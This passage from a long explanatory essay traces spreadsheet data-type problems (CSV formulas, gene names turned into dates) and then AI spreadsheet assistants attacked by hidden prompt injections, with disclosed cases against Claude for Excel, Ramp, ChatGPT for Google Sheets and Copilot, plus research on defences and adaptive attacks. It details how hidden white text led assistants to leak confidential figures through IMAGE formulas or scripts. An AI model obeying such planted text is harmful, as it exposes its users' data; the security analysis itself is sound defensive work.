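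Their program, Escape Excel, protects such text by turning it into a formula. It writes the gene name SEPT1 as ="SEPT1", which Excel displays as SEPT1. Most of Excel's text functions work on the result, though splitting text into columns requires converting the formulas back to text first. The method suits a file meant only for Excel, since other software would read the equals sign and quotes as part of the name.

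### Declaring a column as text

The person opening the file can avoid the need for escaping by using Excel's Text Import Wizard, which lets users choose a type for each column, as Office Watch explains. Excel keeps every entry in a text column unchanged, whatever its first character. This is structural separation, although the user has to set it up for each import.

Many people never see the wizard, because Excel skips it when they double-click a CSV file. Welsh and colleagues list other limits: choosing types is slow for a table with many columns, and it does not work for a column that mixes text and numbers or, in 2017, for any column beyond the 256th.

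LibreOffice shows a preview in its import dialog, but for years the preview could be misleading. Martin Häcker, who maintained web applications, complained in the LibreOffice bug tracker that the preview showed formulas as text and the program then evaluated them. He had learned of the danger from an attack on Luca, a German app for tracing coronavirus contacts.

The discussion had started some years earlier, when LibreOffice was at version 6.0. One participant, Mike Kaganski, favoured correcting the documentation and leaving the program unchanged. Kaganski argued that billions of existing files had to keep working and that the way people used them had become the standard, regardless of Shafranovich's document. Nobody estimated how many of those files contained formulas. The participants considered closing the report without a fix.

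Häcker proposed a transition that might take five to ten years. LibreOffice would first offer a setting to import everything literally, later warn about files with content it would interpret, and finally make literal import the default. Rathke (2021), a LibreOffice developer at Red Hat, moved faster, adding an "Evaluate formulas" box to the import dialog on August 31 and leaving it unticked by default. The change appeared in version 7.3.

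With the box unticked, LibreOffice stores any cell that begins with an equals sign as text. LibreOffice only has to apply its own rules, whereas an exporter has to allow for every character that any spreadsheet might treat as the start of a formula. Häcker's tests suggest why checking for one character was enough. LibreOffice calculated -3+2 when Häcker typed it but left it unchanged on import.

Rathke kept the old behaviour where a change might break existing work. LibreOffice still evaluated formulas by default when users pasted text or split it into columns, and when a script used import settings from before the option existed. A company that converts uploaded files automatically may therefore have to turn evaluation off itself.

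LibreOffice also has an older option to treat every quoted field as text "with no exception". The CSV format itself doesn't give quotation marks this meaning. If the exporter quotes all text correctly and leaves numbers unquoted, an attacker's formula stays text and a refund stays a number. But the option is off by default, and the exporter cannot turn it on from inside the file.

### Gene names that became dates

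Researchers have measured how often spreadsheets misread gene names. Excel reads SEPT2, short for Septin 2, as September 2. It also turns MARCH1 into March 1, and the laboratory identifier 2310009E13 into a very large number in scientific notation. No attacker is involved, but Excel infers the cell's type just as it does with formulas.

Biologists described the problem in 2004. In *Gene name errors are widespread in the scientific literature*, Ziemann, Eren and El-Osta (2016) searched the Excel files that accompanied papers in 18 journals from 2005 to 2015. Of the 3,597 papers with gene lists, 704 (19.6%) contained converted names. They opened the suspect files to confirm the errors. In 166 of the 987 affected files, no other column identified the genes, so a reader could not recover the original names from the file.

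The study attracted a lot of attention, and Ziemann later helped check whether the attention had reduced the errors. In *Gene name errors*, Abeysooriya, Soria and colleagues (2021) examined papers from 2014 to 2020 and found errors in 30.9% of those with Excel gene lists (3,436 of 11,117).

The rise from 19.6% to 30.9% does not mean that scientists had become more careless, because the second survey covered many more journals and its software recognised an error that the first had missed. Spreadsheets store a date as a count of days since 1900, so a gene name that has become a date can turn into a five-digit number if someone formats the cell as text. Such numbers accounted for about 16% of the affected files in a subsample. Within the second survey, which used one method throughout, the share of affected papers was 30.1% in 2014 and 31.4% in 2020, so publicity had made no visible difference.

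These percentages count papers with at least one error, so they don't measure how much of the data was wrong. Welsh and colleagues found that Excel converted only 34 of 59,726 human gene names. They estimated that an experiment that singled out 5% of all genes would typically include one or two of those 34. Some scientists have argued that the errors rarely affect a paper's conclusions, but Abeysooriya and colleagues consider them a symptom of a larger problem, because spreadsheets make such changes without warning and the changes are hard to notice among thousands of rows.

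Excel's guess about what is a date also depends on the user's language. Abeysooriya and colleagues found AGO2 converted to a date in August, probably by a copy of Excel set to Italian, Spanish or Portuguese. A list of risky names compiled on a computer set to English would miss it.

Google Sheets and LibreOffice changed in opposite directions. In 2016, Ziemann and colleagues reported that Google Sheets did not change gene names that users typed or pasted, and that LibreOffice had no way to turn date conversion off permanently. By the 2021 study, Google Sheets converted the names and LibreOffice no longer did.

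### Renaming the genes

The HUGO Gene Nomenclature Committee, which approves the names of human genes, decided in 2020 to change the names that Excel misread. MARCH1 became MARCHF1, SEPT1 became SEPTIN1 and DEC1 became DELEC1. *Genenames.org* explains that advising people to change their Excel settings had clearly not solved the problem. *The importance of being the HGNC* puts the total at 27 genes and notes that users could have avoided the errors by formatting their spreadsheets correctly. But they were often working with tens of thousands of names and didn't know Excel was changing any.

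Like escaping, renaming alters the data to suit the program that reads it. The new names survive saving and copying, but older files keep the old names, and the change did not cover every species. When Abeysooriya and colleagues loaded gene names from animals, plants, fungi and other organisms into Excel, it converted 1,544 of them.

Errors continued after the renaming. *Gene Updater*, which describes a web tool for repairing the names, examined 81 files with gene names from papers published in June 2022 and found date errors in 28. The sample is small and came from journals on a site that tracks these errors, so the usual rate may be lower. The tool could not repair every file, because MARC1 and MARCH1 both turn into March 1, and nobody can tell which gene the date replaced without another column that identifies it.

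### Excel's settings for automatic conversion

In 2022, Microsoft began letting users turn off some of Excel's data conversions. *Control data conversions in Excel*, a post by Microsoft product manager Fifadra, announced three settings for people testing new versions of Office. These let users keep leading zeros, keep all the digits of long numbers, and stop Excel from reading the letter E as scientific notation. Microsoft planned a setting for dates but had not finished it.

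That setting arrived in 2023, 19 years after biologists first described the problem. Fifadra announced in *Control data conversions in Excel for Windows and Mac* that all users of recent versions could now stop Excel from turning a continuous string of letters and numbers into a date. The gene surveys all cover earlier years, so they can't show whether the setting helped.

Excel still converts data by default, and users have to turn off each conversion in the settings. They can also turn on a warning that appears when Excel is about to convert something in a CSV file and lets them open the file once without conversion. The settings do not apply while a macro is running.

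None of the four settings concerns formulas. A user can keep MARCH1 as a gene name by turning off all the conversions, but can't use these settings to keep =1+2 as text.

### Why the dependable fixes came late

Marking a column as text works for any entry, including attacks nobody has thought of yet. LibreOffice's rule for quoted fields does too, provided that the exporter quotes them correctly. Turning off "Evaluate formulas" in LibreOffice also keeps any formula as text. Adding apostrophes or tabs and renaming genes work only if somebody has correctly predicted which entries a spreadsheet will treat as something other than text.

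A file format that records the type of each cell would also solve the problem. Welsh and colleagues considered one of Microsoft's XML formats in 2017 but rejected it because the files would be larger, different versions of Office handled them differently, and many scientific tools expected plain text, which is one reason people use CSV.

Software makers worried more about existing files than about the programming. Rathke's change to LibreOffice added only 169 lines, including the new box in the dialog. Automatic conversion is also useful to most people who open a table of sales and want to add up the numbers. There is less reason to evaluate formulas in CSV files by default, since the exporting program can write the result of a calculation instead.

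The import wizard also made it easier to leave Excel's default unchanged. Because a careful user could choose the right data type, each misread file looked like the user's mistake. Biologists and developers of exporting applications had to prevent the errors themselves, even though they could not change Excel.

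## AI assistants inside spreadsheets: disclosed flaws of 2025 and 2026

Importing a column as text stops a spreadsheet from evaluating its contents, but an AI assistant in the spreadsheet still reads the words and may act on them. The user usually types a request in a sidebar, and the assistant reads the workbook, writes formulas and edits cells. A sentence in an imported table may therefore lead the assistant to write a formula.

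The security company PromptArmor published three such flaws between November 2025 and May 2026, in products from Anthropic, Ramp and OpenAI. PromptArmor sells a service that monitors the AI products its customers buy, so it benefits when the risks look large. But each vendor responded by changing the product or saying it had fixed the problem, which is good evidence that the flaws were real. PromptArmor demonstrated the attacks but didn't report any actual victims or how often the attacks failed.

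### Claude for Excel: an approval request without the formula

PromptArmor's *CellShock* describes an attack from November 18, 2025, when Anthropic's Claude for Excel was still in private beta. In the demonstration, a user was building a financial model in a new workbook that held the company's revenue, costs and projections. To compare the company with its industry, the user copied growth statistics from an outside source into a second sheet. The copied material also contained instructions in blue text on a blue background, which a person would overlook but Claude would read.

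The user then asked Claude to summarise the model against the industry data and produce a visualisation. The hidden text had misrepresented an ordinary Excel function as a tool for making one, and Claude believed it:

1. Claude summarised the confidential figures, including revenue growth and margins.
2. It prepared a formula with the IMAGE function, which displays a picture from a web address, and included the summary in the address.
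3. It asked the user for permission to edit the sheet, and the user agreed.
4. Excel evaluated the formula and requested the picture. The attacker's server recorded the address, and with it the company's figures.

The approval request was titled "Add visualization" and described Claude's proposed action as "set a cell range". Both descriptions were accurate, but the request did not show the formula or the web address. The user had just asked for a visualisation and had no reason to refuse.

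The picture was a single white pixel. In some runs, Claude checked the cell before the picture had loaded, treated it as an error and replaced it with a normal chart. Excel had already sent the data by then, and the chart overwrote the formula that would have revealed the leak.

Excel can warn users before a workbook connects to an outside service. It gave no warning here because the user had created the workbook on their own computer. According to PromptArmor, Excel also omits the warning for trusted documents and files in trusted locations. These exemptions depend on the workbook's history, which is a poor guide to its safety once somebody has pasted a stranger's table into it.

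Anthropic had added a fuller warning by the time PromptArmor tested the public beta on November 24. PromptArmor's *Ramp’s Sheets AI Exfiltrates Financials* describes a red notice that appears when Claude is about to insert a formula that can contact the network. The notice displays the whole formula, so a careful user could now notice an unfamiliar web address.

In the retest, however, the warning did not always appear. PromptArmor suspected that a language model was deciding when to show it. If so, the protection relied on the kind of judgement that the hidden text had already misled. Ordinary software could instead search each new formula for the names of functions that contact the network, and the search would give the same result however persuasive the hidden text was.

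Anthropic had also made a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, the default. PromptArmor found it much more resistant, though not immune. Users could still choose the older Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remained vulnerable to the original attack after the update. The public beta also let users upload files and images to the chat, so hidden text could reach Claude that way too.

### Ramp's Sheets AI: no approval request

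Ramp, a financial software company, offers a spreadsheet with a built-in assistant called Sheets AI. In an almost identical demonstration, a user with a confidential financial model imported industry statistics that contained white text on a white background, then asked the assistant to compare the model with the statistics. The assistant inserted an image formula whose address contained the confidential figures.

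Ramp's assistant could edit the spreadsheet without asking the user for approval. Claude's users did receive a question, but it did not help them. In both products, the data left as soon as the spreadsheet evaluated the formula, so reviewing the finished sheet would have been too late.

PromptArmor reported the flaw to Ramp on February 19, 2026, and wrote again on February 27 and March 13. Ramp confirmed receipt on March 14, explaining that the report had arrived while the company was switching disclosure programmes. On March 16, Ramp said it had resolved the issue. PromptArmor published that statement but didn't describe the change, so outsiders can't tell whether Ramp added an approval request, blocked certain formulas or did something else.

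### Plain language in, a formula out

The data left these two products the same way it left Google Sheets in Mauer's and Miller's attacks. But Mauer and Miller had to get a working formula into the victim's spreadsheet, and an exporter could prevent that by escaping the formula.

The hidden text in PromptArmor's demonstrations could begin with an ordinary letter, so escaping would not change it, and a text column would preserve it exactly. The spreadsheet correctly treated the imported cell as text, but the assistant read that text as an instruction and wrote a new formula in another cell. Because this formula came from the user's own assistant, the spreadsheet did not treat it as text.

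PromptArmor's *AI in Excel and Google Sheets* compares these flaws with macro viruses and argues that controls such as the Mark of the Web and rules about signed macros no longer apply "because the dangerous content is just text". That is right about how the attack gets in. A table of growth rates contains no macro for a signature check to examine, and the Mark of the Web is attached to a file, so it does not carry over when someone copies cells into another workbook.

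It is less true of how the data gets out. PromptArmor's first recommendation to companies after the Claude test was that administrators restrict Excel features that make network requests. This works whether a formula comes from a person, a CSV file or an assistant. The formula is also much easier to find than the hidden text, because it must use one of a limited number of functions.

### ChatGPT for Google Sheets: a script instead of a formula

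OpenAI's add-on for Google Sheets was new when PromptArmor examined it. Android Authority's *Tired of creating and editing spreadsheets?* (2026) introduced it on May 6 as a tool for building sheets, cleaning up data and fixing formulas. People had downloaded it more than 185,000 times by May 27, when PromptArmor published *ChatGPT for Google Sheets Exfiltrates Workbooks*. The add-on could also run scripts in Apps Script, Google's language for automating its office programs.

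The demonstration again began with a financial model, an imported table and hidden white text. When the user asked ChatGPT to help integrate the imported data into the model, it ran a script the attacker controlled. The script had the permissions the user had granted to the add-on, which extended beyond the open workbook. It copied the financial model, found a link in it to a budgeting workbook and copied that as well. It kept following links this way until it had taken 12 workbooks.

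The script could also edit workbooks, open a pop-up that asked for a password, or cover the ChatGPT sidebar with an imitation run by the attacker. In the earlier demonstrations, the attacker received only what the assistant had written into one formula.

The attack worked even when the user had turned off the add-on's "Apply edits automatically" setting. A commenter on the forum Hacker News suggested that the setting may not have covered the script because the script was not editing the sheet. The commenter also asked why running a script with access to files and the internet did not require its own permission. The add-on's stop button could not interrupt a script that had already started.

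Another commenter disputed that the attack had manipulated the model. The user had told ChatGPT to follow the step-by-step workflow in the imported sheet, so on this view the attacker had deceived the user and ChatGPT had done as it was told. The objection has some force, because the request did make part of the sheet instructions. But the user had asked for an update to one financial model and could not see the text that led to the script. A human assistant given the same request would be unlikely to think it covered sending 12 workbooks to a stranger. The demonstration is weaker evidence than the other two that a model will obey text the user presented purely as data. It is stronger evidence that the add-on had too much power and too few checks.

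PromptArmor had reported the flaw on May 8 and received an automatic reply. It wrote again on May 12 and May 18, heard nothing, and published. A member of OpenAI's security team then said on Hacker News that the report had "slipped through a crack in our disclosure pipeline". OpenAI had removed the model's ability to generate Apps Script code, was reconsidering how it isolated the add-on, and planned to check similar features in its other products.

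Anthropic's fuller warning still protected only users who read the formula and recognised a suspicious address. OpenAI's change closed this route even if the model followed the hidden text and the user noticed nothing, but users also lost any legitimate automation the scripts had provided.

Microsoft took 27 years after the first macro virus, Concept in 1995, to block macros from the internet by default in 2022. By then companies were using macros for a great deal of work. OpenAI's add-on was only weeks old, so few businesses can have depended on its scripts, and that probably made the scripts much easier to remove.

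PromptArmor also criticised OpenAI's documentation for leaving out the add-on's ability to run scripts and the risk of prompt injection. In July 2026, OpenAI's *ChatGPT for Excel and Google Sheets* still did not mention prompt injection. It advised users to duplicate important files before using the tool and to review formulas and changed cells before relying on them. This advice helps against mistakes, but duplicating a file does not recover data that has already leaked. OpenAI's *Prompt injections* calls resistance to such attacks "a hard, open problem".

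### Functions that need the user's confirmation

Anthropic was more open about the risk. A version of Anthropic's *Use Claude for Excel* available in June 2026 listed the functions for which Claude asks the user to confirm:

| What Anthropic's list covers | Functions |
|---|---|
| Running commands | DDE |
| Running code | FORMULA, EVALUATE, CALL |
| Access to files | IMAGE, FOPEN, FWRITE, FCLOSE, DIRECTORY, FILES |
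| Fetching data from outside | The CUBE functions, TRANSLATE, WEBSERVICE, STOCKSERIES, STOCKHISTORY |
| Importing from outside | FILTERXML, IMPORTFEED, IMPORTHTML, IMPORTXML, IMPORTDATA |
| Cell references that can change | INDIRECT |
| Details of the system | INFO, RTD, REGISTER.ID |

Much of the list consists of features used in earlier spreadsheet attacks. It includes DDE, although Excel has not started other programs through DDE by default since 2022. FOPEN and FWRITE, which open and write to files, belong to the Excel 4.0 macro language, which Microsoft restricted at about the same time. The four functions whose names begin with IMPORT come from Google Sheets. Anthropic listed IMAGE under file access, but in PromptArmor's demonstration it was dangerous because it contacted a web server.

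INDIRECT, by contrast, is included because it turns text into a cell reference, so someone reading the formula may not be able to tell which cell it will use.

A list like this is easier to maintain than a list of suspicious phrases because Microsoft decides which functions Excel has. But it has to be complete, so Anthropic would have to update it whenever Microsoft added a function that could reach the network. The confirmations also work only if users keep reading them, and experience with macro warnings gives reason to doubt that they will.

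The newer documentation, also titled *Use Claude for Excel*, no longer lists the formulas that trigger a confirmation request. It tells users that Claude will ask for confirmation before a "risky operation" and that they should review these requests carefully. Both versions state that Claude does not support macros or VBA, so it has no equivalent of the scripts that OpenAI had to remove.

Anthropic's main advice is to use Claude for Excel only with trusted spreadsheets. In the June version, Anthropic lists downloaded templates, vendor files, collaborative documents and data imports as examples of what to avoid. It also acknowledges that it had found cases in its own testing in which an attacker could get Claude to leak sensitive information, change financial records or destroy data.

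Following this advice would rule out much of the work the same page recommends. Its suggested tasks include copying line items from a PDF invoice into a template and fitting imported CSV data to the user's standard format. Invoices generally come from other companies, and though the user may know and trust the supplier, that doesn't tell them who wrote every field in the supplier's export. In 2014, Kettle raised the same objection to Excel's warnings.

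The newer version also describes conversations that span an open workbook, a presentation, a document and the user's inbox. The same conversation may then include both a trusted workbook and an email that anyone could have sent.

### CVE-2026-26144: a bug in Excel that reached Copilot

On March 10, 2026, Microsoft fixed CVE-2026-26144, an Excel flaw that involved its assistant, Copilot. The flaw was cross-site scripting, in which a program puts outside text into a web page without proper escaping and the text runs as code. According to Microsoft's advisory (2026), an attacker could potentially make Copilot's Agent mode, in which the assistant carries out tasks itself, send data out over the network without a click from the user.

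Accounts of the flaw disagree about how serious it was and what the victim had to do. Microsoft's advisory gives these details:

- **Severity.** Microsoft rated the flaw Critical, the highest level on its own scale. On the separate CVSS scale, which runs from 0 to 10, Microsoft scored it 7.5, or High.
- **User interaction.** None.
- **Preview Pane.** Not a way to trigger the attack.
- **Exploitation.** Microsoft knew of no attacks and considered them unlikely.

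One disagreement comes from a second CVSS score in the GCVE (2026) record. NIST rated the flaw 4.7 (Medium) and listed user interaction as required. The record's public description does not mention Copilot, so NIST may have scored the flaw as ordinary cross-site scripting, which often requires someone to open a page. Microsoft knows its own code and had the original report, so its answer on user interaction deserves more weight.

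Secondary sources then mixed the two assessments. STAR Labs' *CVE-2026-26144* (2026) puts NIST's score of 4.7 beside Microsoft's Critical rating and lists user interaction as required. *Zero‑click excel bug weaponizes Copilot for data disclosure* (2026), a note by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, suggests that the preview pane could trigger the attack, but Microsoft's advisory rules this out.

Zero Day Initiative, a programme that buys vulnerability reports from researchers, calls the flaw a simple bug in *The March 2026 Security Update Review* (2026) but expects more attacks of this kind. The review notes that flaws which only disclose information rarely receive a Critical rating, but considers the rating justified here. An ordinary bug became more serious because the assistant could collect data and send it elsewhere.

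Microsoft has not published how the code in the file got Copilot to act. But the flaw was in how Excel handled text for a web page. Programmers know how to correct that kind of mistake, and unlike the flaws PromptArmor found, Microsoft could fix this one with an update to Excel.

### Hidden text in files that Copilot reads

Cyber Security News' *Copilot Prompt Injection Vulnerability* reports on a similar attack against Microsoft 365 Copilot that the researcher Adam Logue published in October 2025, a few weeks before the Claude demonstration. When a user asked Copilot to summarise an Excel file, hidden white text in several of the file's sheets led it to retrieve the user's recent emails instead.

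Copilot drew a diagram containing a false login button, and the emails were sent out only if the user clicked it. According to daily.dev's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Arbitrary Data Exfiltration via Mermaid Diagrams*, Microsoft then removed the interactive parts of such diagrams. Like OpenAI's removal of scripts, this blocked one route for taking data out and did not require the model to recognise every hidden instruction. Logue received no bounty because Microsoft's reward programme did not cover this version of Copilot at the time.

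Newer models detect more of these hidden instructions. For ShiftMag's *AI agents aren’t safe from prompt injection, and spreadsheets prove it* (2026), a developer gave Claude three Excel files, each containing an invented cloud hosting offer, and asked it to choose the cheapest. The file with the most expensive offer also contained elaborate hidden instructions to declare that offer the winner. Even at a low reasoning setting, Claude Sonnet 5 reported the hidden text, ignored it and chose the right offer.

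The developer then replaced the instructions with a single false figure that the comparison depended on. Sonnet 5 used it and picked the most expensive offer. So did the larger Opus 5, although it usually mentioned the figure in a note. The article counts this as prompt injection, although the figure contained no instruction and Claude correctly treated it as data. Checking the figure against an independent source would have prevented the mistake, but even a perfect boundary between data and instructions would not have.

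*Hackers build zero-click attacks in Microsoft Copilot* (Fadilpašić, 2026) reported on December 5 on three further attacks on Copilot, named ReLeak, that use similar methods to steal data. The closest parallel to the macro viruses came in July and used Word.

The researcher Håkon Måløy found that hidden instructions in a Word document could make Copilot alter the numbers in a report and copy the instructions into the finished file. Constantin (2026) explains in *Microsoft Copilot’s ‘Word worm’ still works 144 days after disclosure* that this file could then affect the next document Copilot produced from it. Unlike the Concept virus, Måløy's attack needed no macro, because the instructions were text and Copilot copied them itself.

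Måløy writes in *Context Collapse, Part 3* (En Klype Salt, 2026) that Microsoft received the exact prompts, videos and steps to reproduce the attack. Måløy had planned to publish after 90 days but extended the deadline twice, to 144 days. Microsoft made two fixes in that time, but neither closed the underlying flaw.

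## Can a language model be given text it will not obey?

OpenAI and Microsoft each blocked one way for data to leave, but their assistants could still act on hidden text in a workbook. LibreOffice handled CSV files more directly and stopped evaluating formulas on import. A model that could read documents this way would treat nothing in them as an instruction. Databases are the most successful precedent for this approach.

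### How a parameterised query works

Suppose a website looks up customers by name. In the unsafe design, the website's program pastes whatever a visitor typed into a command written in SQL, the usual language for databases, and sends the combined text to the database. The database relies on punctuation to separate the command from the name, so a visitor who types the right punctuation can end the name early and add a command.

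A parameterised query changes the order of events:

1. The program sends the command with a placeholder where the name will go.
2. The database parses the command and settles what it will do, which is to search one table for rows whose name column equals a value it does not have yet.
3. The program sends the name separately.
4. The database compares the name with the entries in that column.

The parser has finished before the last step, so if the visitor typed SQL, the database searches for a customer with that text as a name and finds no match. The advantage over escaping is that neither the programmer nor the database needs a list of dangerous characters.

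Even with such a good fix, websites took a long time to become safe. David C places the peak of SQL injection around 2010, when many websites depended on databases and few had protected them. A decade of break-ins and leaks led to better defaults, and the flaw is now rare in websites.

### Why a prompt has no such step

When a developer asks a model to summarise an email, the request and the email are tokens in one sequence, and the model computes each new token from all of them. The task is never fixed, so text in the email can change it. Sending the request first doesn't prevent this, because the email still influences everything the model writes afterwards.

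A database can compare two names without understanding either, but a model has to understand what the sender of an email wants in order to summarise a request for payment. Understanding the request requires much of what the model would need to carry it out. Whether it goes on to act on the request depends on what it learned in training, which nobody can inspect as a list of rules.

According to Malwarebytes' *Prompt injection is a problem that may never be fixed, warns NCSC* (2025), the UK's National Cyber Security Centre had suggested two years earlier that prompt injection might become the "SQL injection of the future". David C now considers the comparison dangerous because it leads experienced web developers to expect an equivalent of the parameterised query. The argument is roughly that a database already treats commands and values differently, so a fix only has to enforce that difference,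 whereas a model only predicts the next token. Detecting attacks, training the model to favour instructions and highlighting the data all try to add the distinction to a technology that lacks it. They can make attacks rarer, but some risk will remain.

David C therefore prefers to call a model an "inherently confusable deputy". In computer security, a confused deputy is a program that someone tricks into using its permissions to do what they lack permission to do themselves. Programmers can usually fix such a program, but they should assume that a model will sometimes be fooled. An organisation that cannot tolerate this may have to do the job without a model.

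David C writes only that it is "very possible" that nobody will ever fully prevent these attacks. The argument shows that today's models come with no guarantee, not that a guarantee is impossible. Engineers were able to add a boundary between data and instructions to processors after the original design, but a processor's circuits never run memory marked as non-executable, whereas a model has to learn what a mark means. A real boundary needs marks that outsiders cannot forge and a system that always obeys them, and researchers have made much more progress on the marks than on getting models to obey them.

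### Marks around the data

In the simplest attempt, the developer puts delimiters, such as tags, around the email and tells the model not to follow any instructions between them. Delimiters help, even those that nobody designed for this purpose. Khodayari, Acharya and Zhang (2026), in *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, asked 13 models to summarise webpages that contained real injections. When the pages were converted to plain text, compliance with the injections reached 8% for smaller models. When the text kept structural cues, such as which words came from a comment or a heading, compliance dropped to between 0.2% and 1.1%.

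To compare such measures, researchers need a definition of separation. Zverev and colleagues, whose test with the group of crows counts telltale words, derived that count from a more general formula:

separation(g) = average of D( g(s, x + d), g(s + x, d) )

Here g is the model, which takes an instruction s and some data d and gives a probability for each possible answer. x is a stray request, and D measures how far apart two sets of probabilities are. The formula compares the model's probabilities when x is in the data with its probabilities when x is among the instructions, and averages the difference over many examples. There are far too many possible answers to compute D directly, so the researchers count telltale words instead.

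The score does not measure whether the model is useful, so the researchers also recorded utility, the share of cases in which the model carried out the stray request when that request was placed in the instructions instead of the data.

The 2024 results are dated, but they show a trade-off between separation and utility. Seven small open models averaged a separation score of 37.5% when the developer relied only on the system and user roles. Careful wording and tags raised the average to 52.6%. Further training raised it to 95.5%, but utility fell from 67.8% to 50.0%. For one Llama 2 model, utility fell from 83.3% to 16.5%. Some of these models had apparently learned to ignore requests in general, not just stray ones.

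GPT-4 did much better. With the best prompt, its separation score rose from 20.8% to 95.3%, and its utility also rose. It still carried out hundreds of requests that it had been told to treat as data. It may also have had an advantage, because the researchers had used it to write much of the test.

### Training the model to ignore planted requests

StruQ (2024) encloses the real instruction in reserved delimiter tokens and trains the model to follow only instructions inside them. Some training examples contain data with planted instructions, paired with responses that follow only the real instruction. An application can strip the reserved tokens from incoming text, so an outsider can't simply type them.

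SecAlign, published in 2025, uses preference optimisation, which trains a model on pairs of answers to the same prompt. One answer does what the user asked and the other obeys the planted instruction. Training makes the first more likely and the second less likely. A later version, Meta SecAlign, was meant to protect agents as well.

Both methods train the model on examples to respect the marks. The examples cannot cover every way of phrasing an instruction, so the protection depends on how the model behaves when an attacker writes something unlike them.

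### A different form for data tokens

ASIDE marks data tokens by changing the list of numbers that represents each one. It splits the list into pairs and rotates each pair a quarter turn, so that (a, b) becomes (−b, a). The rotation keeps the distances between data tokens the same, so the model can reuse what it has already learned about them. But the word "send" in an email now enters the model as different numbers from "send" in an instruction.

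The application determines which tokens are rotated, and no wording in the email can change that, so this mark can't be forged the way a tag can. ASIDE is the closest method described here to sending a name to the database separately from the query.

Zverev and colleagues added the turn to six models with 7 to 13 billion parameters and trained them on about 52,000 ordinary tasks that included no attacks. They compared each one with a conventional model that had the same training, along with delimiters and a prompt explaining them. Separation scores rose by between 12 and 44 percentage points, with little change in usefulness. The average success rate of attacks fell on all four tests of indirect injection:

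| Test | Conventional model | ASIDE |
|---|---|---|
| BIPIA, text | 14.7% | 4.9% |
| BIPIA, code | 15.3% | 8.8% |
| StruQ, attacks of a familiar kind | 45.6% | 28.1% |
| StruQ, attacks of a new kind | 45% | 36% |

Results varied widely between models, which the averages don't show. On the last test, the rate for Qwen3 fell from 45.3% to 7.6%, while for the smaller Llama 2 it rose from 45.3% to 50.2%.

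The researchers also checked that the turn itself was responsible. When they left the numbers for a planted request unturned, as they would be for an instruction, and changed nothing else, the ASIDE model carried out the request almost twice as often.

In their tests on Llama 3.1, a simple classifier could tell from the model's internal activity whether a token belonged to the instructions or the data, with no errors from the first layer on. Yet attacks on the same model still succeeded between 4% and 47% of the time, depending on the test. The model's internal activity distinguished instructions from data, but the model did not always act on that distinction. A parameterized database query avoids this problem because the database never passes the value to its parser.

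### What happened when the attackers adapted

The tests of ASIDE used fixed sets of attacks, as did most tests of other defences. A real attacker who fails will try something else. *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 published defences against attackers who could adapt in this way. Some were meant to stop prompt injection and others jailbreaks, in which users try to get a model to break its developer's rules.

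In the automated attacks, a program proposed some text, tried it on the defended model, scored the result and used the best attempts to write the next ones. The researchers also ran a competition with more than 500 human participants. Most of the defences had originally reported attack success rates near zero. Against the new attacks, the rate was above 90% for most of them. The defences against prompt injection included these:

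| Defence | How it works | Success of adaptive attacks |
|---|---|---|
| Spotlighting | Uses special marks to set parts of the prompt apart | Over 95% |
| Prompt Sandwiching | Repeats the user's request after the data | Over 95% |
| StruQ | Trains the model to follow only marked instructions | Every case tested |
| Meta SecAlign | Trains the model to prefer the user's task | 96% |
| Protect AI, PromptGuard, Model Armor | A separate detector looks for attacks | Over 90% |
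| PIGuard | A separate detector looks for attacks | 71% |
| MELON | Runs the task twice and compares the actions | 76%, or 95% if the attacker knew the method |

On a fixed set of attacks, Meta SecAlign had let through only 2%, and the two prompting methods as little as 1%.

The attacks that beat the trained models were usually worded like instructions from the system, even though they sat inside data whose marks should have made them harmless. This fits the finding by Ye, Cui and Hadfield-Menell that a text's style can outweigh its tags when a model infers who is speaking.

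Detectors had a different weakness: many successful attacks read like ordinary office notes about procedure, so a detector strict enough to catch them would also have blocked a lot of legitimate text. Khodayari and colleagues had the same problem with a simpler filter. They searched 1.2 billion web addresses and two other sources for almost 4,000 phrases typical of injections, and about half of the 31,206 matches were not injections. Some of these false matches came from tutorials and news articles about prompt injection.

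Nasr and colleagues gave their attackers plenty of computing power, and in the tests of detectors the attacking program had access to the detector's confidence scores. Many criminals would have less computing power and less information. The study tested whether each defence could be broken, not how much effort that would take, so the percentages don't predict how often attacks will succeed in practice. But they do show that a near-zero success rate on a fixed list of attacks is weak evidence of safety. ASIDE was not among the 12 defences, and its own results come from the kind of test that Nasr and colleagues criticise.

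People were still the best attackers. On a subset of the tasks, the automated search succeeded in 69% of cases, while the human participants collectively succeeded in all of them.

### Figures for the models of 2026

Some developers now publish how often attacks succeed over repeated attempts. These figures appear in system cards, the reports on tests and risks that accompany a new model. According to VentureBeat, the February 2026 card for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 broke the results down by type of task, number of attempts and safeguards. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attempts failed. When the model operated a computer through its screen, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time without safeguards. By the 200th attempt, the rate was 78.6% without safeguards and 57.1% with them.

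The next models were far more resistant. *Prompt Injection Robustness*, a set of notes on the card for Claude Mythos Preview, gives these success rates for attackers:

| Model | Using a computer, one attempt | Using a browser, no safeguards | Using a browser, with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 17.8% | 80.4% | 7.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 12.0% | 55.4% | 4.1% |
| Claude Mythos Preview | 0.43% | 0.7% | 0% |

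The 0.7% is one success in 148 cases. With so few, even zero successes would be compatible with a true rate of about 2%.

In June, Anthropic reported that Claude Mythos 5 had the best result so far on an outside test of prompt injection by the security company Gray Swan. In coding tasks, attacks that adapted over 200 attempts per scenario succeeded 0.41% of the time against its sister model, Fable 5, compared with 2.09% against Claude Opus 4.8. These figures come from Digital Applied (2026), an agency that read the card that Mythos 5 and Fable 5 share.

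According to OpenAI's figures, published on October 7, GPT-6 Sol resisted 99.99% of direct injections and 97.13% of indirect ones, which arrive in material the model reads (Cross, 2026, *GPT-6 Sol Scores 97.13% on Indirect Injection Defense*). Indirect injections are the kind that matters for an agent reading a stranger's spreadsheet, and 2.87% of them succeeded. The two companies use different tests, so their numbers don't show whose model is safer.

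Results also depend on who writes the attacks. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* tests models on long office tasks, such as analysing a bond portfolio and recommending a trading strategy. The company reports successful attacks on leading models from every provider, including Google's Gemini 4 Carbon, which it says had withstood every attack in all other known benchmarks. PromptArmor has a commercial interest in such findings.

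### Whether a very low rate is enough

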